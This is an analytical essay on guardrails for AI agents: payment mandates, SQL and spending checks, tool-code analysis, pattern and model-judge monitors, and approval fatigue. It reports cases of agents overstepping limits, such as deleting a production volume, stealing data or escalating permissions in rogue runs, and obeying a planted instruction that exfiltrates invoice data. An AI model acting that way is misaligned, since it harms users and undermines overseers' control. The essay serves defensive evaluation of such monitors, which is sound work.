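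Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, puts the limits in a document that the buyer signs. Suppose she wants an agent to buy headphones for at most $80 while she's away. The agent drafts a mandate, a statement of what it may do. AP2's *Payment Mandate* says the mandate can restrict the amount, the total budget, the merchants and the payment method. Software that doesn't use a language model shows her the draft, and she signs it. The mandate includes a key that identifies the agent, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.

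When the agent finds a pair, the merchant signs the exact order, and the agent signs a second mandate for it. The merchant checks the order against the buyer's limits, and the company that supplies her payment details checks the payment against them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code and treats the agent as a potential attacker. If the buyer is present, she approves the exact order herself.

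To prevent the agent from using one approval for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule is addressed to the agent, even though the agent is the only participant the protocol treats as untrusted. The company that supplies the payment details is probably better placed to enforce the rule, since it receives every payment request.

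When Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, it also released version 0.2, which added support for purchases with no human present (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is developing the payment standards. In late July, Lumar (2026), which tracks such standards, listed AP2 as in early pilots and had found no verified production use by a third party. So there is no evidence yet of how often AP2's limits stop a legitimate purchase or miss a bad one.

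AP2 and Stripe's tokens are both designed for buying. When a shop's agent sends money back to customers, neither limits how much it refunds.

### Working out a tool's effects from its code

Databases and payment providers have permissions of their own, but many of an agent's tools don't, and a tool may do things that aren't in its description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also sends statistics about the file over the network. The researchers, all at Brown University, propose examining a tool's code to work out what it can do.

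First, an analysis program reads the code without running it and lists the kinds of effects it could have, such as writing files or sending data. Before each call, the agent's software compares this list with the user's policy. The list can't show which file the tool will write, because the path arrives only with the call, so the tool's developer puts each effect inside a small sandbox that checks the actual path just before writing. The analysis then confirms that the developer has covered every effect and that no code can alter the policy on its way to the sandbox.

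Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three programming scenarios, each with a legitimate and a harmful version. The combined method gave the right result in all six cases. The analysis alone was right in five, but blocked a legitimate file edit. A single sandbox around all the tools, with one fixed policy, was right in three, the same as no protection. The sandbox blocked a programmer's intended change to a settings file but let the agent publish a secret key.

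The method's designers picked the six cases themselves, so the results demonstrate the method but don't establish its error rate. The researchers also assumed that a correct policy was available for each request. The prototype works only on tools written in the programming language Rust, and its analysis can't follow what happens inside a database or a web service. The prototype can restrict which internet domains a tool contacts, but that restriction wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS. A rule that let the agent contact Railway to change a web domain would also have let it send `volumeDelete`, and only Railway could have told the two requests apart by their effects.

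### The reply from people who prefer rules on calls

Supporters of rules on calls reply that permissions are too coarse. hoop.dev, which sells a gateway for such rules, says that a narrow credential keeps an agent from inheriting a person's broad rights but doesn't stop it from sending a command that violates policy. The refund agent's account shows the problem. It has permission to change the status of orders, so this statement marks all 60,000 of them as refunded:

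```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
```

The grant can't limit changes to one order at a time, but either the parse tree check or the row limit would stop the statement. An agent with permission to delete customers can still delete the wrong one, and a card with a $200 limit can still be used to pay a fake invoice for $150. The database can calculate exactly what a statement will do, but it has no record of what the customer asked for.

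The shop could narrow the agent's permissions by withdrawing `UPDATE` and turning the `mark_refunded` tool described earlier into a procedure inside the database. This would prevent the bulk update even if the agent bypassed its tools. But the agent could still choose the wrong order or call the procedure thousands of times.

People also set permissions in advance, and they make mistakes. Crane believed his token could only manage domains. A permission that is too broad produces no errors, so it can go unnoticed until an agent uses it. If a permission is too narrow, the agent gets an error the first time it needs more access, and a developer in a hurry may respond by granting everything.

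## How often the rules are wrong

A fixed rule can give the same wrong answer every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper about checking tool calls with logic rules, says of its own system that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A single missing exception or incomplete fact about a tool can cause a wrong decision.

A rule can be wrong because the software parses the call incorrectly or because the rule's condition is a poor proxy for harm. A better parser can fix only parsing errors.

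### Misread calls and poor conditions

The four SQL checks in the earlier table made ten mistakes on seven statements. Four were misreadings, such as mistaking a customer's note for a deletion. In the other six, the software parsed the statement correctly. It blocked `DROP TABLE tmp_totals` because dropping a table is usually harmful, and it allowed the deletion with the mistyped year because a `WHERE` clause usually means somebody chose the rows carefully.

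Published rules can also block harmless queries. One of He and colleagues' database rules forbids any query that contains the text "TRUNCATE". In MySQL, TRUNCATE is also a function that cuts off decimal places, so the rule would block `SELECT TRUNCATE(total, 0) FROM orders`, even though that query changes no data.

Yuan and colleagues give a sample policy for making a database read-only, which searches the `query` field for uppercase words such as `DROP` and `DELETE`. As printed, the search is case-sensitive, so `drop table customers` passes, although the database treats it the same as the uppercase version. If a tool names its field `sql` instead of `query`, the policy blocks every call, because the format treats a missing field as a match.

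A spending cap that handles units, signs and missing amounts almost never misreads a call, because it only compares two numbers. Nearly all of its errors come from the condition, since the size of a refund is a weak sign of whether the customer is owed it. A pricing rule in He and colleagues' e-commerce set has the same weakness. It requires a new product's price to be above zero, which stops a price of −$80 but allows $0.80 for $80 headphones.

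Suppose the shop holds every refund above $100, and in one month it gets 980 legitimate requests and 20 fraudulent ones (these numbers are invented). Sixty of the legitimate requests are for more than $100, so the false positive rate is 6.1%. Fourteen of the fraudulent requests are for $100 or less, so the false negative rate is 70%. These errors all come from the rule itself, since the software read all 1,000 amounts correctly.

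That 70% makes the cap look worse than it is, because a cap is meant to limit the size of a loss. If the 14 missed refunds average $60 and the 6 held ones average $400, the cap misses $840 of the $3,240 total, or 26%.

The shop can work out the false positive rate from its own records before it turns the cap on. The false negative rate is harder to work out because the shop may not know which past refunds were fraudulent.

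### Aegis: 22 patterns, one call at a time

Yuan and colleagues' system, Aegis, searches all the text in a tool call for 22 patterns. Seven of them match SQL injection, and the rest match things like prompt injection, dangerous shell commands and attempts to read password files. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers assembled from documented techniques. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%.

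All six were ordinary database queries with `OR` in the condition. A query like this one would be typical:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid' OR status = 'shipped'
```

The pattern matches `OR` because injection attacks such as `' OR '1'='1` depend on it. Parsing the query wouldn't be enough to prevent the false alarm, because the `OR` is part of the condition. The pattern can't distinguish a condition the agent meant to write from one an attacker injected.

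The 1.2% is an average over all 500 calls, which also included file reads, web requests and text processing. If 100 of the calls were queries, for example, the false positive rate among queries would be 6%. An agent that writes sales reports could therefore run into this pattern on far more than 1.2% of its calls, while an agent that only reads files might never run into it.

Neither figure is precise. Six out of 500 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6% to 2.6%, and 48 out of 48 is consistent with missing up to about 6% of similar attacks. The miss rate in actual use could be higher, because the researchers took the 48 attacks from well-known techniques of the kind the patterns look for, rather than sampling randomly from the attacks an agent will meet. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't exhaustive and that the system may miss unfamiliar variants.

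We also learn little about destructive SQL from the test, because its SQL patterns are written to detect injection. Blocking a plain `DROP TABLE customers` requires a separate policy like the read-only one above, and the researchers report no error rate for that policy.

### StepShield: 847 patterns, one run at a time

A much larger set of patterns did far worse. *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) applied 847 regular expressions to 216 runs by coding agents. Half of the runs were clean and half were rogue, meaning the agent at some point did something like steal data or give itself extra permissions. The patterns raised an alarm in 93 of the 108 rogue runs (86.1%) and in 84 of the 108 clean ones (77.8%).

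The patterns flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs, but also 78% of the others. Flagging 78% of all runs at random would have caught about nine fewer rogue runs, and with only 108 runs of each kind, that difference could be chance.

The researchers also tested a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read each step together with the five before it. It flagged 103 of the rogue runs (95.4%) and 6 of the clean ones (5.6%). GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, so the judge cost only about 30 cents per 1,000 steps.

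There is reason to discount both results, because a language model wrote the runs as scripts and no agent carried them out. The model was instructed to work through a task and, for a rogue run, to begin a particular violation at a particular step. Another model may recognise staged misbehaviour more easily than real misbehaviour.

The results also changed on a larger set of 1,278 runs, again half of them rogue, which Felicia and colleagues used for side experiments. On that set, the patterns had fewer false positives than the judge.

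| Runs | Guard | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216, from new templates | Patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| 216, from new templates | Model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| 1,278, from familiar templates | Patterns | about 31% | 18.6% |
| 1,278, from familiar templates | Model judge | 62% | 36.4% |

The 31% is a calculation from the patterns' overall accuracy on the larger set, which an earlier version of the paper gives as 56%.

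Felicia and colleagues say the clean runs in the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made the patterns unusually unlikely to flag those runs by mistake. They say the same runs were unusually hard for the judge, which is less obvious. They regard the 216 new runs as the fairer test. That seems right for the patterns, since a company's agents won't follow the templates a rule's author had in mind. But the judge's error rate fell so much, from 36.4% to 5.6%, that neither figure should be taken as the error rate of model judges in general.

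The patterns' alarms were also often late. On the larger set, 26% of the patterns' detections came within three steps of the first harmful action, compared with 59% of the judge's. Within one step, the figures were 11% and 34%. Late alarms still help when an agent is gradually copying files to an outside server, but they don't help much with `DROP TABLE`, which does all its damage in one step. The 86.1% therefore probably overstates how useful the patterns are against destructive SQL.

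### Policy-First Tooling: the cost to finished tasks

Sigdel and Baral's simulation, which they call Policy-First Tooling, measured whether the work still got done, which the other two studies did not. They made about a fifth of the eligible scripted calls unsafe or invalid. Their strictest rules, which added approval for risky calls to the limits on arguments and budgets, blocked 68.1% of the unsafe calls and 6.7% of the harmless ones. Under these rules, the share of tasks that finished successfully fell to 6.7%, from 35.6% without any rules.

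Each level of strictness had only 45 runs, and the number of runs that finished the task fell from 16 to 3 as the rules tightened. Moving from the second-strictest rules to the strictest raised the share of unsafe calls blocked from 59.7% to 68.1% and cut the finished runs from 6 to 3, but the researchers' test found that either change could be due to chance.

False alarms probably account for only part of the lost tasks, since correctly blocking an unsafe call can also end a scripted task. The strict rules also limited retries, which might have overcome timeouts and other faults built into the simulation. Still, anyone looking only at the 6.7% false positive rate would have expected far fewer lost tasks.

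The strictest rules also let through a surprising share of the unsafe calls, about a third. The researchers drew these calls from short lists they had written themselves, with entries such as a command that erases a disk, and did not disguise them.

None of the three studies reports an error rate for a spending cap or a destructive-SQL check alone. Sigdel and Baral's rules include cost ceilings, but the results combine these with limits on file paths, web addresses and much else. Destructive actions are one of six categories in Felicia and colleagues' rogue runs, and the main figures combine all six. The closest evidence for a cap is therefore the shop's own payment history.

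### Converting calls into runs

The published false positive rates range from 1.2% to 77.8%, but much of this spread comes from the units. Yuan and colleagues counted calls, as did Sigdel and Baral, whereas Felicia and colleagues counted runs. If each call has a probability *f* of a false alarm, independently of the others, then the share of clean runs with at least one is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of calls. To go the other way, *f* = 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/*n*). The table uses runs of 13 calls, which is near the middle of StepShield's range of 3 to 20 steps.

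| Study | Harmless calls stopped | Clean runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 1.2% (measured) | about 14% |
| Sigdel and Baral, strictest rules | 6.7% (measured) | about 59% |
| Felicia and colleagues, patterns | about 11% | 77.8% (measured) |

Even a false positive rate of 1.2% could interrupt one clean run in seven. In the same units, the difference between Aegis and StepShield falls from a factor of 65 to about nine.

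Independence is a doubtful assumption, however, because a fixed rule blocks the same harmless query every time. An agent that needs an `OR` query for one report will probably need it for the next, and the pattern will stop it each time. False alarms are then concentrated in a few runs. A rate of 1.2% per call interrupts 1.2% of runs if the false alarms cluster as tightly as possible, and 15.6% if no run has more than one.

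Clustering of blocked calls helps the average customer, but not a customer whose calls fall in the cluster. If a shop's rules stop 1.2% of calls at random, the blocks are an occasional nuisance, and a retry with slightly different wording may get through. But if the rules stop the same 1.2% every day, the shop's agent can't do one kind of task at all.

The remaining factor of nine has several possible causes, and it isn't possible to separate them using these studies. StepShield has 847 patterns to Aegis's 22, so each step has many more ways to trigger one. Coding agents also write long commands and whole files, which contain more text to match than a short query does. The clean runs in StepShield also came from templates that weren't used to develop the patterns.

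### Actions the rule's author had not seen

That last cause can also raise the number of misses, as two papers on the same set of rules show. Chenglin Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested about 170 rules on 630 actions, mostly commands that programmers and system administrators might run. The rules blocked or warned about 2.1% of the safe actions and missed 6.4% of the dangerous ones. Yang wrote the test after freezing the rules, but then added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap and kept that action in the test. The 6.4% therefore comes from testing the rules on actions that some of them were written to catch.

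In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) then applied a slightly larger version of the rules to a set of actions from areas the rules didn't target, including cloud accounts, software packages and databases. The rules now missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions among the 630 familiar ones, but 52.9% (46 of 87) of those in the new set, even though nobody had adapted the new actions to evade the rules.

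The new set isn't a sample of real work either, because a language model wrote the actions. A person who hadn't worked on the system then labelled them without seeing the original labels. Yang kept only the actions on which both sets of labels agreed, which removed borderline cases that the rules might also have got wrong. The 52.9% is best read as a warning against using a ready-made set of rules for work its author didn't have in mind.

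*AgentTrust* also includes a comparison with a list that a developer might write in an afternoon, made up of 50 regular expressions for well-known dangers such as `rm -rf /`, a command that deletes every file on a computer. The list had no false positives on the 630 actions, but it missed 85.2% of the dangerous ones. So if a vendor advertises a very low false positive rate, the reason may be that its rule hardly ever fires.

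A third paper on the system, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), separates attacks with a fixed signature from attacks that depend on intent. Adding rules helped with the first kind but soon stopped helping with the second. On a set made up mainly of the second kind, the rules classified 48.1% of actions correctly, while four model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The rules' failures here were mostly due to poor conditions rather than misreadings, because the text of the action didn't contain the information the rule needed.

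These comparisons can change depending on how holds are counted. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, one model judge held 47 of 560 dangerous actions for a person to review instead of blocking them. Counting those holds as missed instead of caught raises the judge's miss rate by about eight percentage points, and Yang found that this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A team whose reviewers approve nearly everything should count most holds as misses.

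### How many alarms are right

For the person who reviews held actions, the rate that matters is precision, which falls as harm becomes rarer. StepShield's full test set has a rogue rate of 8.1%, which Felicia and colleagues chose to resemble real use. With *h* = 0.081, the formula from the start gives the patterns a precision of

0.081 × 0.861 / (0.081 × 0.861 + 0.919 × 0.778) = 8.9%.

An alarm raises the chance that a run is rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from it. At the same rogue rate, the model judge's precision is about 60%. Its false positive rate is estimated from only 6 errors in 108 runs, so the true precision could be from about 42% to 76%.

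Real agents probably go wrong less often than this. In OpenAI's illustrative count from its own use of Codex, the judge denied 7 actions in 10,000. If those denials were spread independently over runs of 13 actions, they would affect about 0.9% of runs. The share of runs with a harmful action would be lower if some denials were mistakes.

If one run in a thousand is rogue, the judge's precision falls to 1.7%, or one correct alarm in about 60. The patterns would raise roughly 900 alarms for each correct one. FinVault's results suggested that general safety classifiers have the same trouble with rare events.

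Aegis does better in this calculation, but most of its alarms would still be wrong. If one call in a thousand is harmful and Aegis catches every harmful call, a false positive rate of 1.2% means that about one alarm in 13 is right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To show that a rule is that accurate, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless calls without a single false alarm, which is a much bigger test than any in these studies. Even a perfect score on 500 harmless calls is compatible with a rate of 0.6%.

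*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) directly measured the precision of rules guarding agents built on six different models. Across all six, 71 of the rules' 196 blocks (36%) were justified. Precision varied widely by model, with 11 of 15 blocks justified (73%) when the agent ran on Gemma-4-31B but only 4 of 35 (11%) when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The formula predicts part of this difference, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for the rules to catch. But the rules also stopped 31 harmless actions by the Claude agent and only 4 by the Gemma agent, so the two agents must have done the same kind of work differently. Rules that a company tunes on one model may interrupt the next one far more often.

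Adding a model checker to the rules didn't improve precision in this study. Justified blocks rose from 71 to 191, but unnecessary ones rose from 125 to 404, so the share that was justified fell to 32%. The checker found many errors that the rules had missed, but it added more than two unnecessary blocks for each one.

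## Whether tuning can make the errors acceptable

Tuning can trade a rule's more harmful errors for less harmful ones, but it can't remove them all. This trade is easiest to calculate for a spending cap, because both kinds of error cost money. Each legitimate refund above the cap takes up a reviewer's time, and each wrong refund below it is money the shop shouldn't have paid.

People who publish caps rarely show such a calculation. In sample code from Vercel, a company that hosts web apps, a refund above $100 needs a person's approval. On Shopify's forum, in *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a developer suggests a limit of $200 or the order's value. Either limit could suit one shop and be expensive for another.

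### The cheapest cap

Suppose the shop holds every refund above *t* dollars. Each review costs *r* dollars and catches every error. Refunds of *t* or less go out unchecked. The total cost of the cap is then

*C*(*t*) = *r* × (number of refunds above *t*) + (total value of wrong refunds up to *t*).

Now raise the cap just enough to release one more refund, of size *t*. The shop saves *r* on the review, but it takes on an expected loss of *p*(*t*) × *t*, where *p*(*t*) is the chance that a refund of that size is wrong. Raising the cap saves money as long as the expected loss is smaller than *r*, so the cheapest cap is where

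*p*(*t*) × *t* = *r*.

For example, if a review costs $5 and 1% of $500 refunds are wrong, the expected loss on a $500 refund is also $5, so the cap should be $500.

A single cap only works if the expected loss rises with the amount. It usually should, because the expected loss is the amount times the chance of error, but the chance of error could fall faster than the amount rises. If 10% of $60 refunds were wrong and only 1% of $300 refunds, the expected loss would be $6 on each $60 refund and $3 on each $300 refund. The shop should then review the $60 refunds and release the $300 ones, which no single cap can do.

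The formula also assumes that the shop never recovers a wrong refund, that it never loses customers because of a delay, and that the cap doesn't change what people ask for.

### An invented example with 10,000 refunds

The numbers below are invented. Of 10,000 refunds, 20 are wrong, and each review costs $5. The last column is the expected loss per refund, *p* × *t*, averaged over each row.

| Refund size | Legitimate | Wrong | Average wrong refund | Expected loss per refund |
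|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 7,000 | 4 | $25 | $0.01 |
| Over $50, up to $100 | 2,000 | 4 | $75 | $0.15 |
| Over $100, up to $250 | 780 | 4 | $175 | $0.89 |
| Over $250 | 200 | 8 | $600 | $23.08 |

The expected loss passes $5 between the last two rows, so the formula points to a cap of $250. Adding up the costs gives the same answer:

| Cap | Refunds held | Cost of reviews | Wrong refunds paid | Total cost |
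|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2,996 | $14,980 | $100 | $15,080 |
| $100 | 992 | $4,960 | $400 | $5,360 |
| $250 | 208 | $1,040 | $1,100 | $2,140 |
| None | 0 | $0 | $5,900 | $5,900 |

The $250 cap holds 2.0% of legitimate refunds. It misses 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%), but these account for only 19% of the money. A shop that looked only at the 60% miss rate might lower the cap to $50, which would cost more than twice as much as having no cap.

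The shop doesn't need to know its review cost precisely, because the $250 cap is cheaper than the $100 cap if a review costs more than 89 cents, and cheaper than no cap if a review costs less than $23.08. The $100 cap would be the better choice only if wrong refunds between $100 and $250 were more than five times as common.

The cost of annoying customers could matter more. If each delayed legitimate refund cost the shop more than $18.80 in lost business, having no cap would be cheapest.

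A shop also has to find its wrong refunds before it can count them. It could review a random sample of the refunds it normally releases, but errors on refunds under $50 are too small to justify the expense. Reviewing 500 of these refunds would cost $2,500 and would probably find none of the four wrong ones.

### Tuning a SQL check

A SQL statement doesn't come with a price, so the developer usually tunes a check by changing its conditions. The safest way to start is to log what a new rule would do without letting it block anything:

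```python
verdict = tree_check(sql)
log(tool, sql, verdict)
if verdict == "block" and not trial:
    refuse(sql)
```

After a week or two, the developer reads the statements the rule would have blocked and decides which were legitimate. The new rule blocks nothing during the trial, so any older rules should stay on.

Replaying past statements is faster. A parse tree check needs only the text, so a developer can run it on months of logged queries without touching the database. A row limit also needs the number of rows each statement changed, which the software must have recorded at the time. CrowdSec (2025), which makes a firewall for websites, tests new rules by replaying about a million legitimate requests made on 185 sites. It found that a good collection of legitimate requests was hard to find.

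A company already running an agent has its own log, but the log may contain customers' data. netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* couldn't easily use real logs for that reason, so it produced false alarms by setting a firewall to its strictest level and publishing articles about SQL injection on a test site.

Replay mostly measures false positives, because an ordinary log contains few harmful statements. The developer has to add some by hand, such as the deletion with the mistyped year. Replay also can't show what the agent would have tried next if the rule had blocked a statement.

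Once the developer knows which alarms are false, they can write exceptions. An exception for a table could let the agent drop `tmp_totals`, and an exception for a tool could let only the nightly cleanup empty `sessions`. This is more precise than weakening the rule for everyone. OWASP, a web security non-profit, suggests similar options for a firewall rule that raises false alarms, such as leaving one field out of the search, or making the rule less sensitive and keeping the original for stricter settings.

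An exception that stops false alarms can also let harmful statements through. If Aegis's `OR` pattern skipped the query field, its false alarms would stop, but it would no longer detect injection there. Each exception therefore needs two tests, one with the legitimate statement and one with a harmful statement that closely resembles it. For example, if the reporting tool is allowed to drop `tmp_totals`, the second test should confirm that it still can't drop `customers`.

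Companies can also apply different rules to test and production systems. Arcjet treats changes to a staging system as reversible and advises against requiring approval for them. An agent can then rebuild a test database repeatedly without interrupting anyone. But the software must identify which database it is connected to without relying on the agent, since the agent at PocketOS wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

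Finally, the check can hold a statement for review instead of blocking it, which lowers the cost of a false alarm. The company can use the cost formula to decide which statements to hold if it puts a rough price on the damage. If losing the `customers` table would cost $100,000 and a review costs $5, holding a `DROP TABLE customers` is worthwhile if more than one such statement in 20,000 is a mistake. An agent should rarely need to drop a permanent table, so the reviewer would see very few of these.

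### The OWASP strictness levels

Web firewalls had adjustable rules long before agents did. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of patterns that firewalls use to recognise attacks in requests to a website. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes its four strictness settings, each of which adds rules to those of the level below. Level 1 rarely raises a false alarm. Level 2 suits a site with real customer data, such as an online shop, level 3 is for online banking, and level 4 is for a company's most valuable systems.

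netnea's *OWASP ModSecurity Core Rules Paranoia Mode*, the original proposal for these levels, includes a rule that counts special characters in the data a visitor submits. The rule would raise an alarm after five such characters at one level, three at the next and one at the strictest. Christian Folini, who wrote the proposal, thought a rule's level should depend on how many false alarms it raised on a representative set of legitimate requests. He had no such set, so he proposed assigning levels by judgment and adjusting them later.

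To move from level 1 to level 2, a team can run the new rules without blocking requests, write exceptions for the false alarms, and then turn on blocking. The same kind of trial works for an agent's SQL.

Each matching rule adds two to five points to a request's score, and the firewall blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold. Changing the threshold is therefore a second way to adjust strictness. In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) tested the SQL injection rules on 5,000 attacks and 5,000 legitimate requests. At each level, they set the threshold to block 1% of legitimate requests and measured how many attacks it caught. They also replaced the standard points with weights a statistical model learned from 40,000 labelled examples.

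| Level | SQL injection rules | Attacks caught with standard points | Attacks caught with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.45% | 99.34% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.55% | 99.35% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.55% | 99.35% |

With standard points, the stricter levels did worse. At a fixed threshold, they catch at least as many attacks as the lower levels, since they include all the lower levels' rules. But they also raise so many false alarms that the threshold has to go up to keep the false alarm rate at 1%, and the higher threshold lets attacks through. The learned weights solved this by giving less importance to rules that often matched legitimate requests.

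This is good evidence that tuning can help a lot when there are thousands of labelled examples of both kinds. A shop with 20 known wrong refunds, or one near miss with a `DROP`, can't tune its rules this way. The training and test attacks also came from the same sources, so 99% is probably too high for new kinds of attack.

Other tests of level 1 found similar miss rates. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), level 1 missed 109 of 901 SQL injection attempts by an automated scanner, about 12%. *Web Application Protection Optimization Through Coraza WAF* (Curipallo Martínez, Guevara-Vega and colleagues, 2025) found that level 1 blocked 90% of attacks of many kinds and no legitimate requests. It also tested the same rules on two web servers, using legitimate requests with added special characters. The false alarm rates work out to about 23% on one server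 and 12% on the other at level 2, and about 16% and 89% at level 4. Exceptions that work in one company's setup may therefore not be enough in another's.

Some commercial firewalls raise many false alarms. Microsoft's Azure firewall caught 97.5% of attacks but blocked 54.4% of legitimate requests in a comparison by open-appsec, a competitor that ranked its own product first. According to Global CIO, the test included about a million legitimate requests from 692 websites, and the Azure firewall used an older version of the OWASP rules.

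Loosening or tightening individual rules involves the same trade-off. OWASP CRS's *False negatives, false positives* (2025) describes a set of attacks that got past the rules. Extending four rules to cover another part of the request, at level 2, stopped 82% of these attacks but caused false alarms.

All these rates are for attacks on websites, so a company can't use them to predict how often a check will misjudge its agent's SQL. An agent's queries are probably easier to tune for, because one program with a few jobs repeats itself more than thousands of visitors do. But the warning in OWASP CRS's *Working with Paranoia Levels* (2021) applies to agents too. Folini writes that a security officer who demands level 4 must also allow many weeks for tuning, or customers will complain and managers may switch off the whole rule set.

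### Approval fatigue

The cost formula assumed that a reviewer catches every wrong refund. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of them, holding a refund prevents a smaller loss, and the cheapest cap is where

*p*(*t*) × *t* = *r* / *c*.

If the shop's reviewers only matched the 13.6% catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's study, *r* / *c* would be about $37, more than the expected loss in any row of the example. The $250 cap would then cost about $6,290 in total, compared with $5,900 without a cap. The reviewers would have to catch at least 22% of wrong refunds for the cap to save money.

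An employee who can look up the order should do better than the testers, but perhaps only if the queue is short. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people check each request less carefully as the number of requests grows.

A stricter cap can increase the amount paid out in wrong refunds if the extra cases tire the reviewers. Suppose that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong refunds when the $250 cap sends them 208 cases, but only 40% when the $100 cap sends them 992 (these rates are also invented). The wrong refunds that still get paid total $2,060 under the $250 cap and $3,700 under the $100 cap. With the lower cap, reviewers catch a few more small errors but miss more of the $600 ones.

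Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do read some requests. But they start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts turned off.

Turning off the prompts can lead to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often reviewers prevented damage.

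Reviewers approve fewer unsafe actions when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. They approved 32.5% when they also saw the exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log, and 24.2% when the display connected the relevant events and described their combined effect. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

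With the clearest display, the volunteers also took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and refused more legitimate requests (14% instead of 8%). If the shop's reviewers caught errors at the best rate in this study, the $250 cap would cost about $3,300 and would again be worth having, but the reviewers might refuse around 28 customers who were owed a refund. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers alert. In the shop, only one in 26 held refunds is wrong with the $250 cap, and one in 83 with the $100 cap.

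*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) doesn't fit the idea that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Some approved or denied each of its 18 actions. Others first wrote rules for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, choosing whether the agent should go ahead, ask or never do each one.

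People who wrote rules chose "ask" 81% of the time and saw about 11 prompts on average. They approved 67% of the prompted actions that went beyond the agent's task, compared with 40% for people who saw every action. The difference appeared for both spending and deletion. For example, 61% of the rule writers approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, compared with 32% of the others.

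The comparison isn't fully fair, because the rule writers saw only the actions their own rules sent them. The sessions also lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for reviewers to tire. Still, Yan's results suggest that showing reviewers fewer prompts won't by itself make them careful. The rule writers may have thought their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions.

Fatigue can also spoil the data that a company uses for tuning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. If a company automatically added an exception whenever a reviewer had approved the same statement ten times, it could make a tired reviewer's mistakes permanent. Somebody should check a sample of the approvals before adding the exception.

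### Whether a narrow list is enough

Supporters of fixed rules recommend holding very few actions for approval. Arcjet limits its list to four kinds: moving money, deleting records, sending messages and changing production settings. It leaves out lookups because including them "trains reviewers to click through". It would refuse a deletion unless written instructions allow it for that particular object. Vercel recommends requiring approval only for irreversible actions. For limits on an agent's running time and spending, it advises choosing the failure that would be easier to explain, then adjusting the limits using production data.

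The refund example supports this position, because setting a single number cuts the total cost from $5,900 to $2,140 while holding about one refund in 50. Sigdel and Baral also recommend saving approvals for high-risk operations, but their test simulated the approvals, so it couldn't measure whether a shorter queue makes reviewers more careful. Arcjet and Vercel both sell tools for this kind of control, but neither gives error rates.

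Critics reply that no setting can separate two calls that are identical in everything the rule checks. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, an approved recipient. The same call would have been fine if the file had contained only the totals.

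The critics are right in principle that tuning can't eliminate errors when harmful and harmless calls look the same to a guardrail. If a share *q* of these calls is harmful, blocking them all is wrong for 1 − *q* of them, and allowing them all is wrong for *q*. Tuning can only choose the smaller or less serious error.

More information can help a guardrail separate harmful calls from acceptable ones. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 cases in which an agent was about to break the user's instructions. Information about the user's purpose matters too. When Anthropic showed its model judge only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, the judge missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

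A rule can still help when it can't separate wrong calls from legitimate ones by itself. In the refund example, the amount doesn't distinguish the 8 wrong refunds above $250 from the 200 legitimate ones, but the cap saves money because it sends a small group of large refunds to someone who can look up the order.

Customer account deletions are harder to tune for, because a rule that checks only the SQL statement must hold all deletions of a single customer for approval or none of them. An employee can compare 30 deletions a week with the customers' messages, but at 3,000 the employee will probably start approving them without reading. The shop would then need a check that reads the messages or a way to restore the accounts.

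## Whether the rules hold against rewording and attack

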